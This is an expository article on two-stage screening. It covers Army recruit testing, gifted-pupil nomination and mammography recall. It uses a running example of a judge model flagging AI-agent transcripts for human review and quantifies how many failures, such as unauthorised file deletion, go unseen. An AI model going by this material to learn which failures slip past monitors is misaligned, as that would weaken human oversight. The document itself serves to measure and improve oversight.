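# Two-stage screening: choosing which cases to recall for individual examination, and measuring the failures that are missed

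## What a two-stage screen is

Two-stage screening is a way of finding uncommon cases in a collection too large to examine closely. Every case gets a quick first test, and examiners then look individually at the cases it flags. Clinics can screen for diabetes this way, by giving everyone a blood-sugar reading and giving only people with a high reading a glucose tolerance test, which requires an overnight fast and repeated blood draws. Penn State's epidemiology course notes, *Diagnostic Tests & Disease Screening Studies*, work through an example with 10,000 people in which 2,250 go on to the second test. Evaluators of AI systems use the same design on transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent wrote and did during a task. A language model acting as a judge reads all the transcripts, and people read the ones it flags.

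A two-stage screen clearly saves labour, but the failures it misses are harder to see, because a case that the first test wrongly passes is not recalled for individual examination. The US Army's testing of recruits during the First World War, an early and very large screen, shows both the saving and the missed failures.

### The Army's testing of recruits, 1917–1919

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, a committee of psychologists under Robert Yerkes began preparing mental tests for the armed forces. *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* (Yerkes, 1918) describes a trial in autumn 1917 on nearly 100,000 men, most of them draftees in four training camps. The War Department extended the testing to the whole army in January 1918. Examiners had tested 1,726,000 men by the start of 1919, according to *Report of the Psychology Committee of the National Research Council* (Yerkes,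 1919).

The psychologists already had a test they trusted, the Stanford-Binet. An examiner asked one person questions of increasing difficulty and expressed the result as a "mental age". A mental age of ten meant scoring the same as the average ten-year-old in the group used to calibrate the scale. Testing well over a million men individually was not feasible, so the committee wrote group tests that as many as 500 men could take at once. Yerkes reported in 1919 that a camp staff of four officers, six trained enlisted men and thirty to forty privates could use these tests to examine one to two thousand recruits a day.

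There were two group tests. Alpha had eight parts, most of which required reading English. Beta, for men who could not read English, had seven parts made up of mazes, pictures, shapes and number comparisons, and the examiners explained it largely in pantomime. Brigham (1922), in *A Study of American Intelligence*, describes how men moved between the tests. The book is a eugenic tract and its racial argument deserves no credence, but Brigham had worked on the tests and his account of the procedure is clear. Examiners first assigned men to Alpha or Beta by whether they were literate in English. Men who scored low on Alpha then took Beta as a second chance, and the examiners tried to recall men who scored low on Beta for an individual examination. For English speakers this was usually the Stanford-Binet, and for others a set of puzzles explained by gesture.

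*Psychological examining in the United States army* (Yerkes, 1921) is the 890-page official report of this testing. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) draws largely on that report and gives the shares at each step. About 8% of the men who took Alpha scored so poorly that they also took Beta. About 5% of all men did very badly on one or both group tests and received an individual examination. Yerkes gave a similar figure in 1919, counting more than 83,000 individual examinations among 1,726,000 men, or 4.8%.

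Warne and colleagues describe the last share, 0.5%, as the share of examinees whom the Army discharged. In the 1919 report, Yerkes gives the same percentage, or 7,749 men, but these are men whom the psychological examiners "reported for discharge". The examiners could only recommend discharge, so the figure is safer to read as a count of recommendations. The share had been lower earlier. Yerkes wrote in 1918 that examiners had recommended discharge for slightly more than 0.25% of the 600,000 men tested by July of that year. Perhaps later recruits differed, or examiners came to recommend discharge more readily. The number of cases a screen finds depends on how people run it as well as on how many cases there are.

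A further 1.25% of examinees went to labour units or to battalions that gave preliminary training. Including the 0.5%, roughly a third of the men examined individually were not assigned to regular duty. The other two-thirds had done badly on a group test but were found fit for ordinary service. The designers had expected low scores on the group test to be ambiguous, which is why they included the individual examination. As Warne and colleagues recount, the official report conceded that a score of zero might mean either very low ability or a failure to understand the instructions, and that the test alone could not show which. The designers also shortened Beta's time limits after piloting, partly because generous limits left the test poor at distinguishing between low scorers, the men it was meant to sort. A first-stage test needs to be precise near the cut-off but can be less precise elsewhere.

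In practice, the second stage did not reach everyone it should have. Brigham wrote that "in the rush of examining it was impossible to recall all men" who were due for individual examination. Warne and colleagues report that many men who failed Beta never saw a psychologist individually because the camps lacked the rooms and staff.

Men who passed went on to duty with a letter grade on their records, and the routine gave nobody a reason to examine them further. However, Brigham describes a special experimental group of 1,047 men whom the psychologists studied more thoroughly. Of these, 653 took the Stanford-Binet. Their mental ages ran from 5 to 19, and 280 of them scored 14 or higher, when the average for white draftees was about 13. This group cannot have consisted only of men who had failed a group test. So the Army almost certainly examined some men who had passed, though in small numbers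 and for another purpose, which was to convert scores on Alpha, Beta and the Stanford-Binet to a single combined scale.

The same men could have supplied an estimate of what the group tests missed, if someone had counted how many of those with group scores good enough for duty did badly on the individual test. Neither Brigham's description of the group nor Warne and colleagues' history of the programme gives such a count. Warne and colleagues do cite the official report's correlation of 0.727 between Beta and the Stanford-Binet. This is fairly high, but it leaves nearly half of the variation in one score unaccounted for by the other, so some men would almost certainly have passed Beta and failed the individual test. How many depends on where the cut-offs fell and how the scores scattered around them, which can't be worked out from a correlation.

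The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that Beta could not have measured intelligence, and Warne and colleagues wrote their paper to rebut him. The dispute over what these tests measured does not affect how the routing works.

### "Group" and "recall"

In the Army's programme, a group test was one that many men sat at the same time, each with his own paper and score. Statisticians use "group testing" for a different procedure, in which a laboratory combines samples from many people and runs one test on the mixture, so one result covers them all.

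"Recall" causes more confusion because it has two meanings. In screening, to recall a case is to call it back for individual examination, and the recall rate is the share of all cases called back, about 5% in the Army. In information retrieval, and in most writing on machine learning, recall is the share of the true targets that a search finds, which epidemiologists call sensitivity. The same screen can have a recall of 80% in the retrieval sense and a recall rate of 6.5%. Below, "recall" always means calling a case back, and "sensitivity" means the share of failures found.

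### The measures, on 10,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator holds 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work, and in 200 of them the agent failed, say by deleting files it had no permission to touch. The evaluator does not know which 200, or that there are 200. A judge model makes the first pass and gives every transcript a score for how suspicious it looks. Transcripts that score at or above a chosen value, the recall threshold, go to a person for individual examination. (The Army's scale ran the other way, with low scores triggering the recall.) Assume for now that people examine every flagged transcript and never err. The judge flags 80% of the failures and correctly leaves 95% of the sound transcripts alone, which produces this table:

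| | Failures | Sound transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and recalled | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Unrecalled | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of two numbers in the table. Most are standard in epidemiology, and Penn State defines them from the same four cells. The term "elusion rate" comes from legal document review.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
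|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Failures as a share of all cases | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| Sensitivity | Share of failures that the first pass flags | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of sound cases that it leaves unflagged | 9,310 / 9,800 = 95% |
| Recall rate | Share of all cases sent to individual examination | 650 / 10,000 = 6.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are failures | 160 / 650 = 24.6% |
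| Negative predictive value | Share of unrecalled cases that are sound | 9,310 / 9,350 = 99.57% |
| Elusion rate | Share of unrecalled cases that are failures | 40 / 9,350 = 0.43% |

About three out of four flagged transcripts are false alarms, even with a specificity of 95%, because sound transcripts outnumber failures by 49 to 1. The judge flags 5% of the 9,800 sound transcripts, which is 490, and 80% of the 200 failures, which is 160. Even with a considerably better judge, reviewers would still be reading mostly sound transcripts.

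The predictive values and the elusion rate also change with prevalence, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a worse agent fails in 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts, the judge flags 800 failures and 450 sound transcripts, so the positive predictive value rises from 25% to 64%. The elusion rate also rises, from 0.43% to 2.3%, because 200 of the 8,750 unrecalled transcripts are failures. Penn State treats sensitivity and specificity as properties of the test that the population does not affect. That is a fair approximation as long as the failures are of the same kind. A judge that catches blatant failures but overlooks subtle ones will have lower sensitivity on a batch where most failures are subtle than on one where most are blatant.

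Low elusion rates are easy to misread. The 40 missed failures are only one in 234 of the unrecalled transcripts, but they are one in five of all the failures. The elusion rate also means little without the prevalence. If the evaluator had picked 650 transcripts at random, the expected elusion rate would have been 2%, the same as the prevalence, so using the judge cut it to about a fifth of what chance would give. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because the judge classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 transcripts correctly, or 94.7%, while a judge that flagged nothing would score 98%.

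Calculating all of these measures requires the full table, but the evaluator in the example has only part of it. The judge's output gives the two row totals, 650 and 9,350. The individual examinations split the 650 into 160 failures and 490 false alarms, but the 9,350 remain unsplit. The positive predictive value and the recall rate are therefore known, while prevalence, sensitivity and the elusion rate depend on the empty cells. The judge's sensitivity would be 100% if it had missed no failures and 20% if it had missed 640, yet in both cases the reviewers would have seen the same 650 transcripts, with the same 160 failures. Specificity also depends on the empty cells, but it is about 95% in either case, because sound transcripts are so numerous that moving a few hundred between columns hardly changes the ratio. An evaluator can therefore have a good estimate of how often the judge raises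 false alarms without knowing how many failures it misses.

Whoever runs such a screen has to decide where to set the recall threshold. In Penn State's blood-sugar example, the readings of people with and without diabetes overlap, so a low threshold recalls some healthy people and a high one misses some people with diabetes. Similarly, a lower threshold for transcripts would catch some of the 40 missed failures, but people would have to read more sound transcripts. The evaluator also needs a way to estimate the number of missed failures, since nobody reads those transcripts. Without that estimate, the evaluator cannot tell how many failures a lower threshold could catch or whether the extra reading would be worth it.

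## What the first pass loses

Individual examination corrects the first pass's false alarms but not its misses. In the running example, reviewers clear the 490 false alarms but never see the 40 missed failures, so the two-stage screen cannot find more than 80% of the failures, however good the reviewers are.

It will find fewer if the reviewers sometimes err. The screen finds a failure only if the judge flags it and a reviewer then recognises it, so the overall sensitivity is a product:

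overall sensitivity = first-pass sensitivity × examination's sensitivity among recalled failures

If reviewers recognise 90% of the 160 failures they read, they find 144, and the overall sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. Each further stage multiplies the sensitivity by another factor. Three stages that each keep 90% of the failures reaching them keep 73% overall.

The second factor covers only recalled failures, which reviewers may recognise more or less often than failures in general. Suppose that reviewers would recognise 180 of the 200 failures if they read every transcript, and overlook 20. The overall sensitivity then depends on how many of those 20 are among the recalled failures.

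| The 20 failures that reviewers would overlook | Failures found | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly: 16 recalled, 4 unrecalled | 144 | 72% |
| All among the 40 unrecalled | 160 | 80% |
| All among the 160 recalled | 140 | 70% |

Multiplying 80% by the reviewers' general sensitivity of 90% gives the correct overall sensitivity only in the top row, where the two stages err independently. If the judge and the reviewers both tend to miss subtle failures, the result is closer to the middle row. Fewer failures are lost when errors are shared, because a failure that both stages would miss is lost only once, but the losses are harder to discover. Reviewers who read the unrecalled transcripts would recognise 36 of the 40 missed failures if errors were independent, and only 20 if they coincided. Shared errors on sound transcripts have no such benefit, because the examination clears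 fewer false alarms when the same harmless behaviour misleads both judge and reviewers.

### A model of nomination for gifted programmes

Schools in the United States often select pupils for gifted programmes in two stages. Teachers nominate children who seem promising, and only those children take a full ability test. Nomination is the first pass and the test is the individual examination, though this screen looks for pupils who qualify rather than for failures. McBee, Peters and Miller (2016) calculated how many qualifying pupils such a screen finds in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*.

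Their model comes from classical test theory, which treats an observed score X as a true score T plus a random error E:

X = T + E

The errors are normally distributed with mean zero. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores, Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)). Nominations also have true and observed scores. In the model, teachers who only hand in a list of names rank children on an unspoken scale and name those above some point on it. The correlation between observed nomination scores and observed test scores measures how well the two stages agree.

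A pupil qualifies if their true test score is above the 90th percentile. To enter the programme, a pupil needs an observed nomination score above the nomination cutoff and an observed test score above the 90th percentile. Sensitivity is the probability that a qualifying pupil meets both conditions. McBee and colleagues computed it numerically, assuming that the four scores (true and observed, for both nomination and test) follow a joint normal distribution.

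Giving everyone a test with a reliability of .95, about as high as such tests reach, identifies 84% of qualifying pupils. The test misses the other 16% because random error pushes their observed scores below the cutoff. To see how a nomination stage changes the share identified, McBee and colleagues used the reported correlations between a published teacher rating scale and three ability tests, the CogAT, the WISC-III and the TCS-2.

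| Nomination cutoff | CogAT (correlation .48) | WISC-III (.67) | TCS-2 (.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| 70th percentile | 56% | 69% | 74% |
| 80th percentile | 44% | 59% | 64% |
| 90th percentile | 28% | 40% | 45% |

With a correlation of .48 and a cutoff at the 90th percentile, the screen finds 28% of qualifying pupils, a third of what the test alone would find. The programme also serves only about 3% of pupils, although the school defined it as being for the top 10%.

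In this model, setting both cutoffs at the 90th percentile means that most qualifying pupils fall short of the nomination cutoff. The school wants the top tenth and asks teachers for the top tenth, but pupils who are exceptional on one measure are usually less exceptional on another that correlates with it imperfectly. The average qualifying pupil has a true test score about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but a teacher rating only about 0.86 above it, around the 81st percentile.

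The multiplication rule splits the 28% into two rates. Nomination passes about 32% of qualifying pupils, and the test confirms about 88% of those. The 88% is a little higher than the 84% for all qualifying pupils because nominated pupils tend to be further above the bar, where the test makes fewer mistakes. This is a mild case of shared errors, since borderline pupils are the most likely to fail at either stage.

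McBee and colleagues also calculated the highest nomination cutoff a school can use for the loss it will accept. They measured loss relative to the attainable 84%, so a school that accepts a 5% loss would find about 80% of qualifying pupils.

| Correlation between stages | Cutoff that loses 2% | Cutoff that loses 5% | Cutoff that loses 10% | Cutoff that loses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 19th percentile | 30th | 42nd | 57th |
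| .60 | 28th | 41st | 52nd | 66th |
| .70 | 41st | 53rd | 63rd | 75th |
| .80 | 57th | 67th | 74th | 82nd |
| .90 | 75th | 80th | 85th | 89th |

McBee and colleagues think a correlation of .70 is about the best one could expect from teachers. At that level, keeping 95% of the attainable sensitivity requires a cutoff at the 53rd percentile, so a school looking for the top tenth has to test nearly half its pupils. McBee and colleagues suggest that schools ask teachers to name every child who is above average, not just those they believe to be gifted.

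These percentages come from a model, not from a count of missed pupils. The model uses correlations from the manual of one rating scale. McBee and colleagues suspect that informal nominations do worse, but had no data to show it. The model also applies a single correlation to all pupils, so the children missed in it are those with lower ability or bad luck. If teachers systematically overlook certain groups, an average correlation will hide much larger losses in those groups.

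### A test for every pupil

This appears to have happened in a large Florida school district. In *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, Card and Giuliano (2016) studied what changed when the district added a test for every second-grader in spring 2005. Until then, the district's psychologists had mainly given IQ tests to children referred by a parent or teacher. Only 28% of third-graders identified as gifted were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60% of all pupils.

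The new first pass was the Naglieri Non-Verbal Ability Test, which uses no language and took less than an hour in class. Parents and teachers could still refer children for IQ testing. Most pupils needed 130 points on the Naglieri test for a referral, and then an IQ of at least 130 to qualify as gifted. Pupils who were learning English or received free or reduced-price lunches needed 115 points and an IQ of 116. The IQ thresholds were the same before 2005, so a lower standard cannot explain any rise in the number of gifted pupils.

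Card and Giuliano compared the third-graders of 2004 and 2005, who had not taken the new test, with those of 2006 and 2007, who had. The share placed in the gifted programme rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. Among disadvantaged pupils who qualified for the lower threshold, it rose from 1.4% to 4.3%. The share at matched schools elsewhere in Florida barely changed over the same years. After adjusting for the trend across cohorts, they attribute 2.5 percentage points of the rise among disadvantaged pupils to the screening. Their estimate for other pupils, 0.6 points, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

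These figures give a rough sensitivity for referral. Without the new test, the district would have placed about 1.8% of disadvantaged pupils instead of 4.3%, so referral alone was finding about 42% of the disadvantaged pupils whom the combined system found. The same calculation for other pupils gives about 91%. Both figures probably overestimate referral's true sensitivity, because they leave out qualifying children whom teachers, parents and the Naglieri test all missed. The gap between the figures is more informative than either one, because it shows that referral worked far better for other pupils than for disadvantaged pupils.

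About 80% of the newly found pupils were disadvantaged. Only 29% had English-speaking parents, compared with 74% of the pupils whom referral would have found anyway, and 46% were Hispanic, compared with 16%. Among disadvantaged pupils, the newly found had an average IQ of 124.5, almost the same as the 124.2 of those found by referral, and a fifth scored 130 or more, so they were not all borderline cases. This may be partly because the Naglieri test favours high scorers. But the newly found pupils had clearly lower marks on the state's reading and mathematics tests, which suggests that teachers and parents had been looking for achievement rather than the ability that the IQ test measures. In *What You Don't Look For, You Won't Find*, McBee (2016) offers an explanation of the results based on his research on nomination.

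Some of that preference for achievement survived in the later stages. In a longer working paper, *Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students*, Card and Giuliano (2015) traced what happened to pupils near the Naglieri thresholds. Among disadvantaged pupils, about 10% of those just below the threshold had an IQ test within a year. Just above it, where the first pass had flagged pupils for testing, only about 60% did. Of the disadvantaged pupils near the threshold who reached an IQ of 116, the district placed only about 60%, because psychologists and teachers also applied a checklist of other qualities. Pupils with higher marks were more likely to get the IQ test, and more likely to get a place once they had qualified, so the later stages filtered out some of the pupils with modest marks whom the new first pass had brought in.

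The screening also depended on funding for its second stage. It led to about 1,300 extra IQ tests a year, each taking roughly three hours, and the district paid its psychologists overtime to give them. In 2007, facing a budget crisis, the district cut the overtime. The share of third-graders in the gifted programme fell sharply, even though every second-grader still took the Naglieri test. The district suspended the screening in 2010, and by 2011 the share had returned to its 2004–2005 level. Card and Giuliano point out that this return is evidence against the idea that the share had risen only because the screening made parents and teachers more alert to gifted children.

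In a New York Times column quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Monday Morning Thoughts* (2016), the economist Susan Dynarski identified the district as Broward County. She wrote that it brought back a modified form of universal screening in 2012 but did not achieve the same results. One problem, she wrote, was that the district no longer used the earlier nonverbal test. Broward County Public Schools' *BCPS CogAT Assessment Report 2015* (2015) describes using the CogAT to screen for gifted pupils from under-represented groups. Testing every pupil therefore does not guarantee high sensitivity if the test or the follow-up is poor.

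A later study, *How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students* (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2026), gives some idea of what a missed pupil may lose. It followed about 3,500 disadvantaged pupils whose IQ scores fell within a few points of the 116 threshold. Pupils just above and just below the threshold are similar in ability, so the programme is a plausible cause of the difference in their outcomes. Of the boys in the programme, 74% finished high school on time and enrolled in college within a year, against 46% of similar boys who had just missed the threshold. Girls gained 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The programme had no detectable effect on test scores, and seemed to work through harder courses and, for boys, better mathematics grades.

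The boys who gained most had reported enjoying school least in third grade, and such boys are probably easy for a teacher to overlook. However, everyone in this study had taken an IQ test, so the study does not directly measure the loss to pupils who were never tested.

### When a first pass pays for itself

McBee and colleagues argue that a first pass can only reduce the sensitivity of a screen, which is true if the examination stays fixed. Requiring both a nomination and a passing test score cannot admit more qualifying pupils than requiring the passing score alone, however good the nominations are. If cost is ignored, the best nomination cutoff for sensitivity is therefore the lowest possible one, which amounts to having no first pass.

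Even with a fixed examination, though, a first pass helps by screening out some cases that the examination would get wrong. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of failures and wrongly condemn 2% of sound transcripts, whether or not the judge flagged them. If they read all 10,000 transcripts, they find 180 failures but also report 196 sound transcripts as failures. If they read only the 650 flagged ones, they find 144 failures and wrongly report about 10 sound transcripts. The effect is smaller in the model of gifted programmes. With the CogAT, a nomination cutoff at the 90th percentile lowers the share of admitted pupils who do not truly qualify from 16% to 10%.

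A more serious objection is that the school or evaluator may be unable to afford the same examination for everyone. Broward's larger elementary schools alone had about 19,000 third-graders a year. Giving each a three-hour IQ test would have taken about 57,000 hours, and the district stopped paying for its 1,300 extra tests, which took 3,900 hours. If the budget is fixed, the alternative to a two-stage screen is a cheaper and less accurate examination for everyone.

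According to figures from McBee and colleagues, a test with a reliability of .80 finds 68% of qualifying pupils when everyone takes it. Suppose a district could instead spend the same money on a test with a reliability of .95, giving it only to as many nominated pupils as the budget covers. Suppose also that both tests measure the same ability and that nominations cost nothing.

| Price of the better test, relative to the cheaper one | Share of pupils who take it | Qualifying pupils found, correlation .70 | Qualifying pupils found, correlation .48 |
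|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 81% | 71% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 78% | 64% |
| 3.3 times | 30% | 72% | 56% |
| 5 times | 20% | 61% | 44% |

With a correlation of .70, the two-stage screen beats giving everyone the cheaper test as long as the better test costs less than about four times as much. A first pass can therefore improve the results if the savings pay for a better examination. With a correlation of .48, however, the advantage disappears once the better test costs much more than twice as much. If teachers nominate only the children they rate in the top tenth, the screen finds 28%, less than half of what even a mediocre test with a reliability of .70 would find if everyone took it.

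The first pass also costs money. McBee and colleagues observe that some popular teacher rating scales cost about as much per form as some group ability tests. A school that buys such a scale for every pupil could instead drop the nominations and test everyone for about the same money, and it would probably find more qualifying pupils.

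## How to choose the recall threshold

An evaluator can set the recall threshold by comparing the cost of an examination with the value of finding a failure, by examining as many cases as the budget allows, or by requiring a minimum sensitivity.

To compare these rules on the 10,000 transcripts, we assume that the judge's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for sound transcripts and 2.49 for failures. A threshold of 1.645 then gives the 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity used so far.

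| Recall threshold | Cases recalled | Failures caught | Examinations per extra failure, compared with the row above | Chance that a case exactly at the threshold is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 211 | 113 | – | 23% |
| 1.645 | 650 | 160 | 9 | 5.3% |
| 1.0 | 1,741 | 186 | 42 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 3,219 | 195 | 164 | 0.3% |

As the threshold falls, each additional failure takes more examinations to find. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 adds nearly 1,500 examinations and finds nine more failures. Examining every case below 0.5 would find the last five, but would take well over a thousand examinations for each one.

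The choice of threshold depends on how many transcripts reviewers read per failure at the threshold itself, which can be much higher than the average across all recalled transcripts. At a threshold of 1.645, reviewers read an average of about four transcripts for every failure they find. But a transcript that scores exactly 1.645 has only a 5.3% chance of being a failure, so at that score reviewers read about 19 transcripts per failure.

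### Weighing the cost of an examination

Let c be the cost of one examination, V the expected value of examining a true failure, and p the probability that a particular case is a failure. V should allow for reviewers' mistakes. If finding a failure is worth $1,000 and reviewers recognise 90% of the failures they read, V is $900. Examining the case costs c for certain and gains V with probability p, so the expected net gain is pV − c. The evaluator should therefore recall the case when

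p ≥ c/V

If finding a failure is worth 20 examinations, the evaluator should recall every case with at least a 5% chance of being a failure. Penn State's advice on medical tests follows the same logic. It recommends avoiding false positives when follow-up is costly or risky and the disease is not life-threatening, as with prostate cancer in elderly men, and avoiding false negatives when the disease is serious, fast-moving and easier to treat early.

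A judge's score is usually not a probability, so it helps to restate the rule in terms of scores. The likelihood ratio L(x) is how many times more common a score of x is among failures than among sound cases. Writing π for the prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a case with score x is a failure:

p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) × L(x)

The condition p ≥ c/V is the same as p/(1 − p) ≥ c/(V − c), as long as V is larger than c. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

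L(x) ≥ (1 − π)/π × c/(V − c)

At a prevalence of 2%, the first factor on the right is 49. If a failure is worth 20 examinations, the second is 1/19, so the evaluator should recall transcripts whose scores are at least 2.6 times as common among failures as among sound transcripts. In the example, the threshold is then 1.62. It falls to 0.96 if a failure is worth 100 examinations.

The best threshold also depends on how common failures are. If the agent fails in 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts and a failure is still worth 20 examinations, the best threshold drops from 1.62 to 0.94, even with the same judge. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool for literature searches in which a language model scores every record. Users then adjust the threshold themselves, because the best setting depends on how many relevant records the collection is likely to hold.

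The cost rule requires a reliable estimate of p or L(x) from cases with known verdicts. If the estimate is wrong for low-scoring failures, the threshold will be wrong too. The rule also requires a value for V, and people may disagree about it by a factor of ten. Even so, they can check a proposed threshold by calculating the value it implies. Choosing 1.0 in the example means valuing a failure at about 91 examinations, which is a reason to choose another threshold if that value seems unreasonable.

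Another difficulty is that V can change as the examination proceeds. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a search for prior art, meaning earlier publications that would invalidate a patent application. One such document is enough, so a second is worth nothing. Similarly, an evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent ever deletes files without permission gains nothing from a second deletion, but one who has to repair the damage still benefits from finding each further one.

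Fletcher and Stevenson recommend that the searcher continue while ρ × EVPI > c, where ρ is the probability that the next document is decisive and c is the cost of reviewing it. EVPI, the expected value of perfect information, is how much better the searcher would do on average by knowing the truth before deciding. Under the costs and payoffs they chose, their methods generally gave a higher net value than rules that aim for a fixed sensitivity in tests on patent searches and medical reviews.

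But their formula seems to stop patent searches too early. Suppose the searcher is inclined to file, thinks there is a 20% chance that prior art exists, and would lose $50,000 by filing if it did. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 20% of $50,000, or $10,000. If the next document has a 30% chance of revealing the prior art, assuming it exists, then ρ is 20% × 30% = 6%, and the formula values the document at 6% of $10,000, or $600. But a 6% chance of avoiding a $50,000 loss is worth $3,000. The formula counts the 20% twice, once in ρ and once in the EVPI. The simpler rule p ≥ c/V gives the right answer here, with V at $50,000 until the searcher finds prior art and zero afterwards.

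### The corner of the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases that the test flags, for every threshold. In the example, the curve passes through 80% sensitivity at 5% false alarms, and 93% at 16%. A perfect test would reach the top left corner, where it catches every failure and raises no false alarms. A common recommendation is to choose the threshold whose point is closest to that corner.

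Minimizing the distance to the corner is a poor rule when failures are rare, because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. In the example, one point of sensitivity is two failures, while one point of false alarms is 98 sound transcripts.

The closest point in the example is at a threshold of 1.24, where the screen recalls 1,226 transcripts and catches 179 failures. The likelihood ratio there is exactly 1, so a transcript at the threshold is no more likely to be a failure than one picked at random. Recalling it makes sense only if a failure is worth at least 50 examinations. If only 10 of the 10,000 transcripts were failures instead of 200, the curve and its closest point would stay the same, but reviewers would read about 1,077 transcripts to find nine failures. The rule would then be right only if each failure were worth 1,000 examinations.

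The curve is still useful for comparing judges. Its slope at any point is the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so applying the cost rule means choosing the point where the slope equals (1 − π)/π × c/(V − c). This slope is steep when failures are rare.

### Working to a budget

Many evaluators know how many cases they can examine but not what a failure is worth. They can rank the cases by score and examine them from the top until capacity runs out. If higher scores mean a higher probability of failure, no other selection of the same size would catch more failures on average. Evaluators don't need a value for V or the exact probabilities to use this rule.

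The weakness of recalling a fixed number of cases is that the workload stays the same however many failures there are. With capacity for 650 examinations, reviewers catch 160 of 200 failures. If the agent deteriorates and fails 1,000 times, failures fill most of the top 650 places and the effective threshold rises to about 2.33. Reviewers then catch about 560 failures and miss 440, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 56% when the evaluator most needs it. If the agent improves and fails only 20 times, reviewers still read 650 transcripts and find about 17 failures.

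If many of the lowest-scoring recalled cases are failures, the threshold may be too high. For example, if one in four is a failure, the next few hundred cases below the threshold probably contain many more, which is a good reason for a larger budget.

Working from the top also matters when an organisation has a fixed threshold but too few examiners, as the Army did. The examiners should then skip the cases closest to the threshold rather than those last in the queue, because skipping by queue order would make no use of the scores.

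### Recall rates in mammography

Breast-screening programmes have studied this trade-off more closely than most. Radiologists read breast X-rays and recall women with suspicious findings for further tests. Programmes usually set a ceiling or a range for the percentage of women recalled, which works much like a budget for further tests.

In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 radiologists in the Netherlands to score each examination for suspicion, from −100 to 100, during their normal work in 2019. With these scores, the researchers could calculate what would have happened at other thresholds. They had 40,829 readings and counted every cancer diagnosed within two years, including those found after a clear screen.

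Individual radiologists flagged 2.26% of examinations and detected 5.8 cancers per 1,000. Flagging one percentage point more would have detected an estimated 0.29 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 34 additional women flagged. Flagging one point less would have detected an estimated 0.65 fewer per 1,000, or one fewer for every 15 women no longer flagged. On average the radiologists flagged only four women per cancer detected, so here too the average understates how many more women must be flagged to detect one more cancer.

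Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that Dutch radiologists use about the right recall threshold, just past the point where the detection curve starts to flatten and further recalls find fewer additional cancers. Whether 34 recalls are too many to find one more cancer depends on the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of earlier treatment, which the curve doesn't measure. The researchers acknowledge that the final choice is a matter of policy.

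The Dutch screening programme raised its recall rate after a 2005 simulation suggested that the rate of about 1% was too low. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* compares women screened in 1997–2006 with those screened in 2007–2016. The recall rate rose from 1.2% to 2.8%, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.6 cancers per 1,000 screens. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 41% to 23%. That is about ten extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. The lower threshold may not explain all of the increase in detection, because the Netherlands also moved from film to digital mammography.

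*An analysis of 11.3 million screening tests*, by Blanks, Given-Wilson and colleagues, compared 80 English screening units between 2009 and 2016. They fitted curves showing how detection rises towards a maximum as the recall rate increases, focusing on the detections they considered most important: invasive cancers and high-grade DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts). At women's first screens, a recall rate of 4.6% was enough to reach 95% of maximum detection, and 7.0% was enough to reach 99%. At later screens, the corresponding recall rates were 2.6% and 4.0%.

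| Step towards the maximum | False-positive recalls per extra serious cancer, first screens | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| From 95% to 99% | 90 | 45 |
| From 99% to 99.9% | 585 | 317 |

Detection of low- and intermediate-grade DCIS kept rising with the recall rate. Many of these growths might never have harmed the woman, so a programme that counts all cancers equally will overestimate the benefit of recalling more women. In the cost rule, V falls along with p as the threshold drops.

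The fitted curves are less certain than they look in the figures. In their *Letter to the Editor*, Taylor-Phillips and Kearins point out that one curve is based on five data points between recall rates of 4% and 10%, and that its shape below 4% is extrapolated. The other graphs show no data points. Taylor-Phillips and Kearins also asked whether higher detection reduced the number of cancers that appear between screens. Blanks and colleagues cite a separate English study that found a small reduction, with one fewer such cancer per 180 extra recalls at first screens and one fewer per 80 at later screens.

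Official targets vary widely. The English figures below come from the *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards*, last updated in September 2024. *The Effects of Prior Mammography Screening*, a study from Taiwan, gives the range recommended by the American College of Radiology. The other figures come from van der Waal and colleagues.

| Programme or body | First screens | Later screens |
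|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | below 2.5% for all screens | below 2.5% for all screens |
| England, "achievable" level | below 7% | below 3% |
| England, "acceptable" level | below 9% | below 4% |
| European guidelines of 2006, "desirable" level | below 5% | below 3% |
| American College of Radiology | 5–12% for all screens | 5–12% for all screens |

The newer European guidelines give no target. Recall rates vary partly for practical reasons, such as how often women are screened and how common cancer is among them. But Blanks and colleagues assume that the differences between the Dutch, British and American rates mainly reflect different views on how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer detected. A programme that copies another country's recall rate would therefore also be adopting that country's view.

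### Guaranteeing a sensitivity

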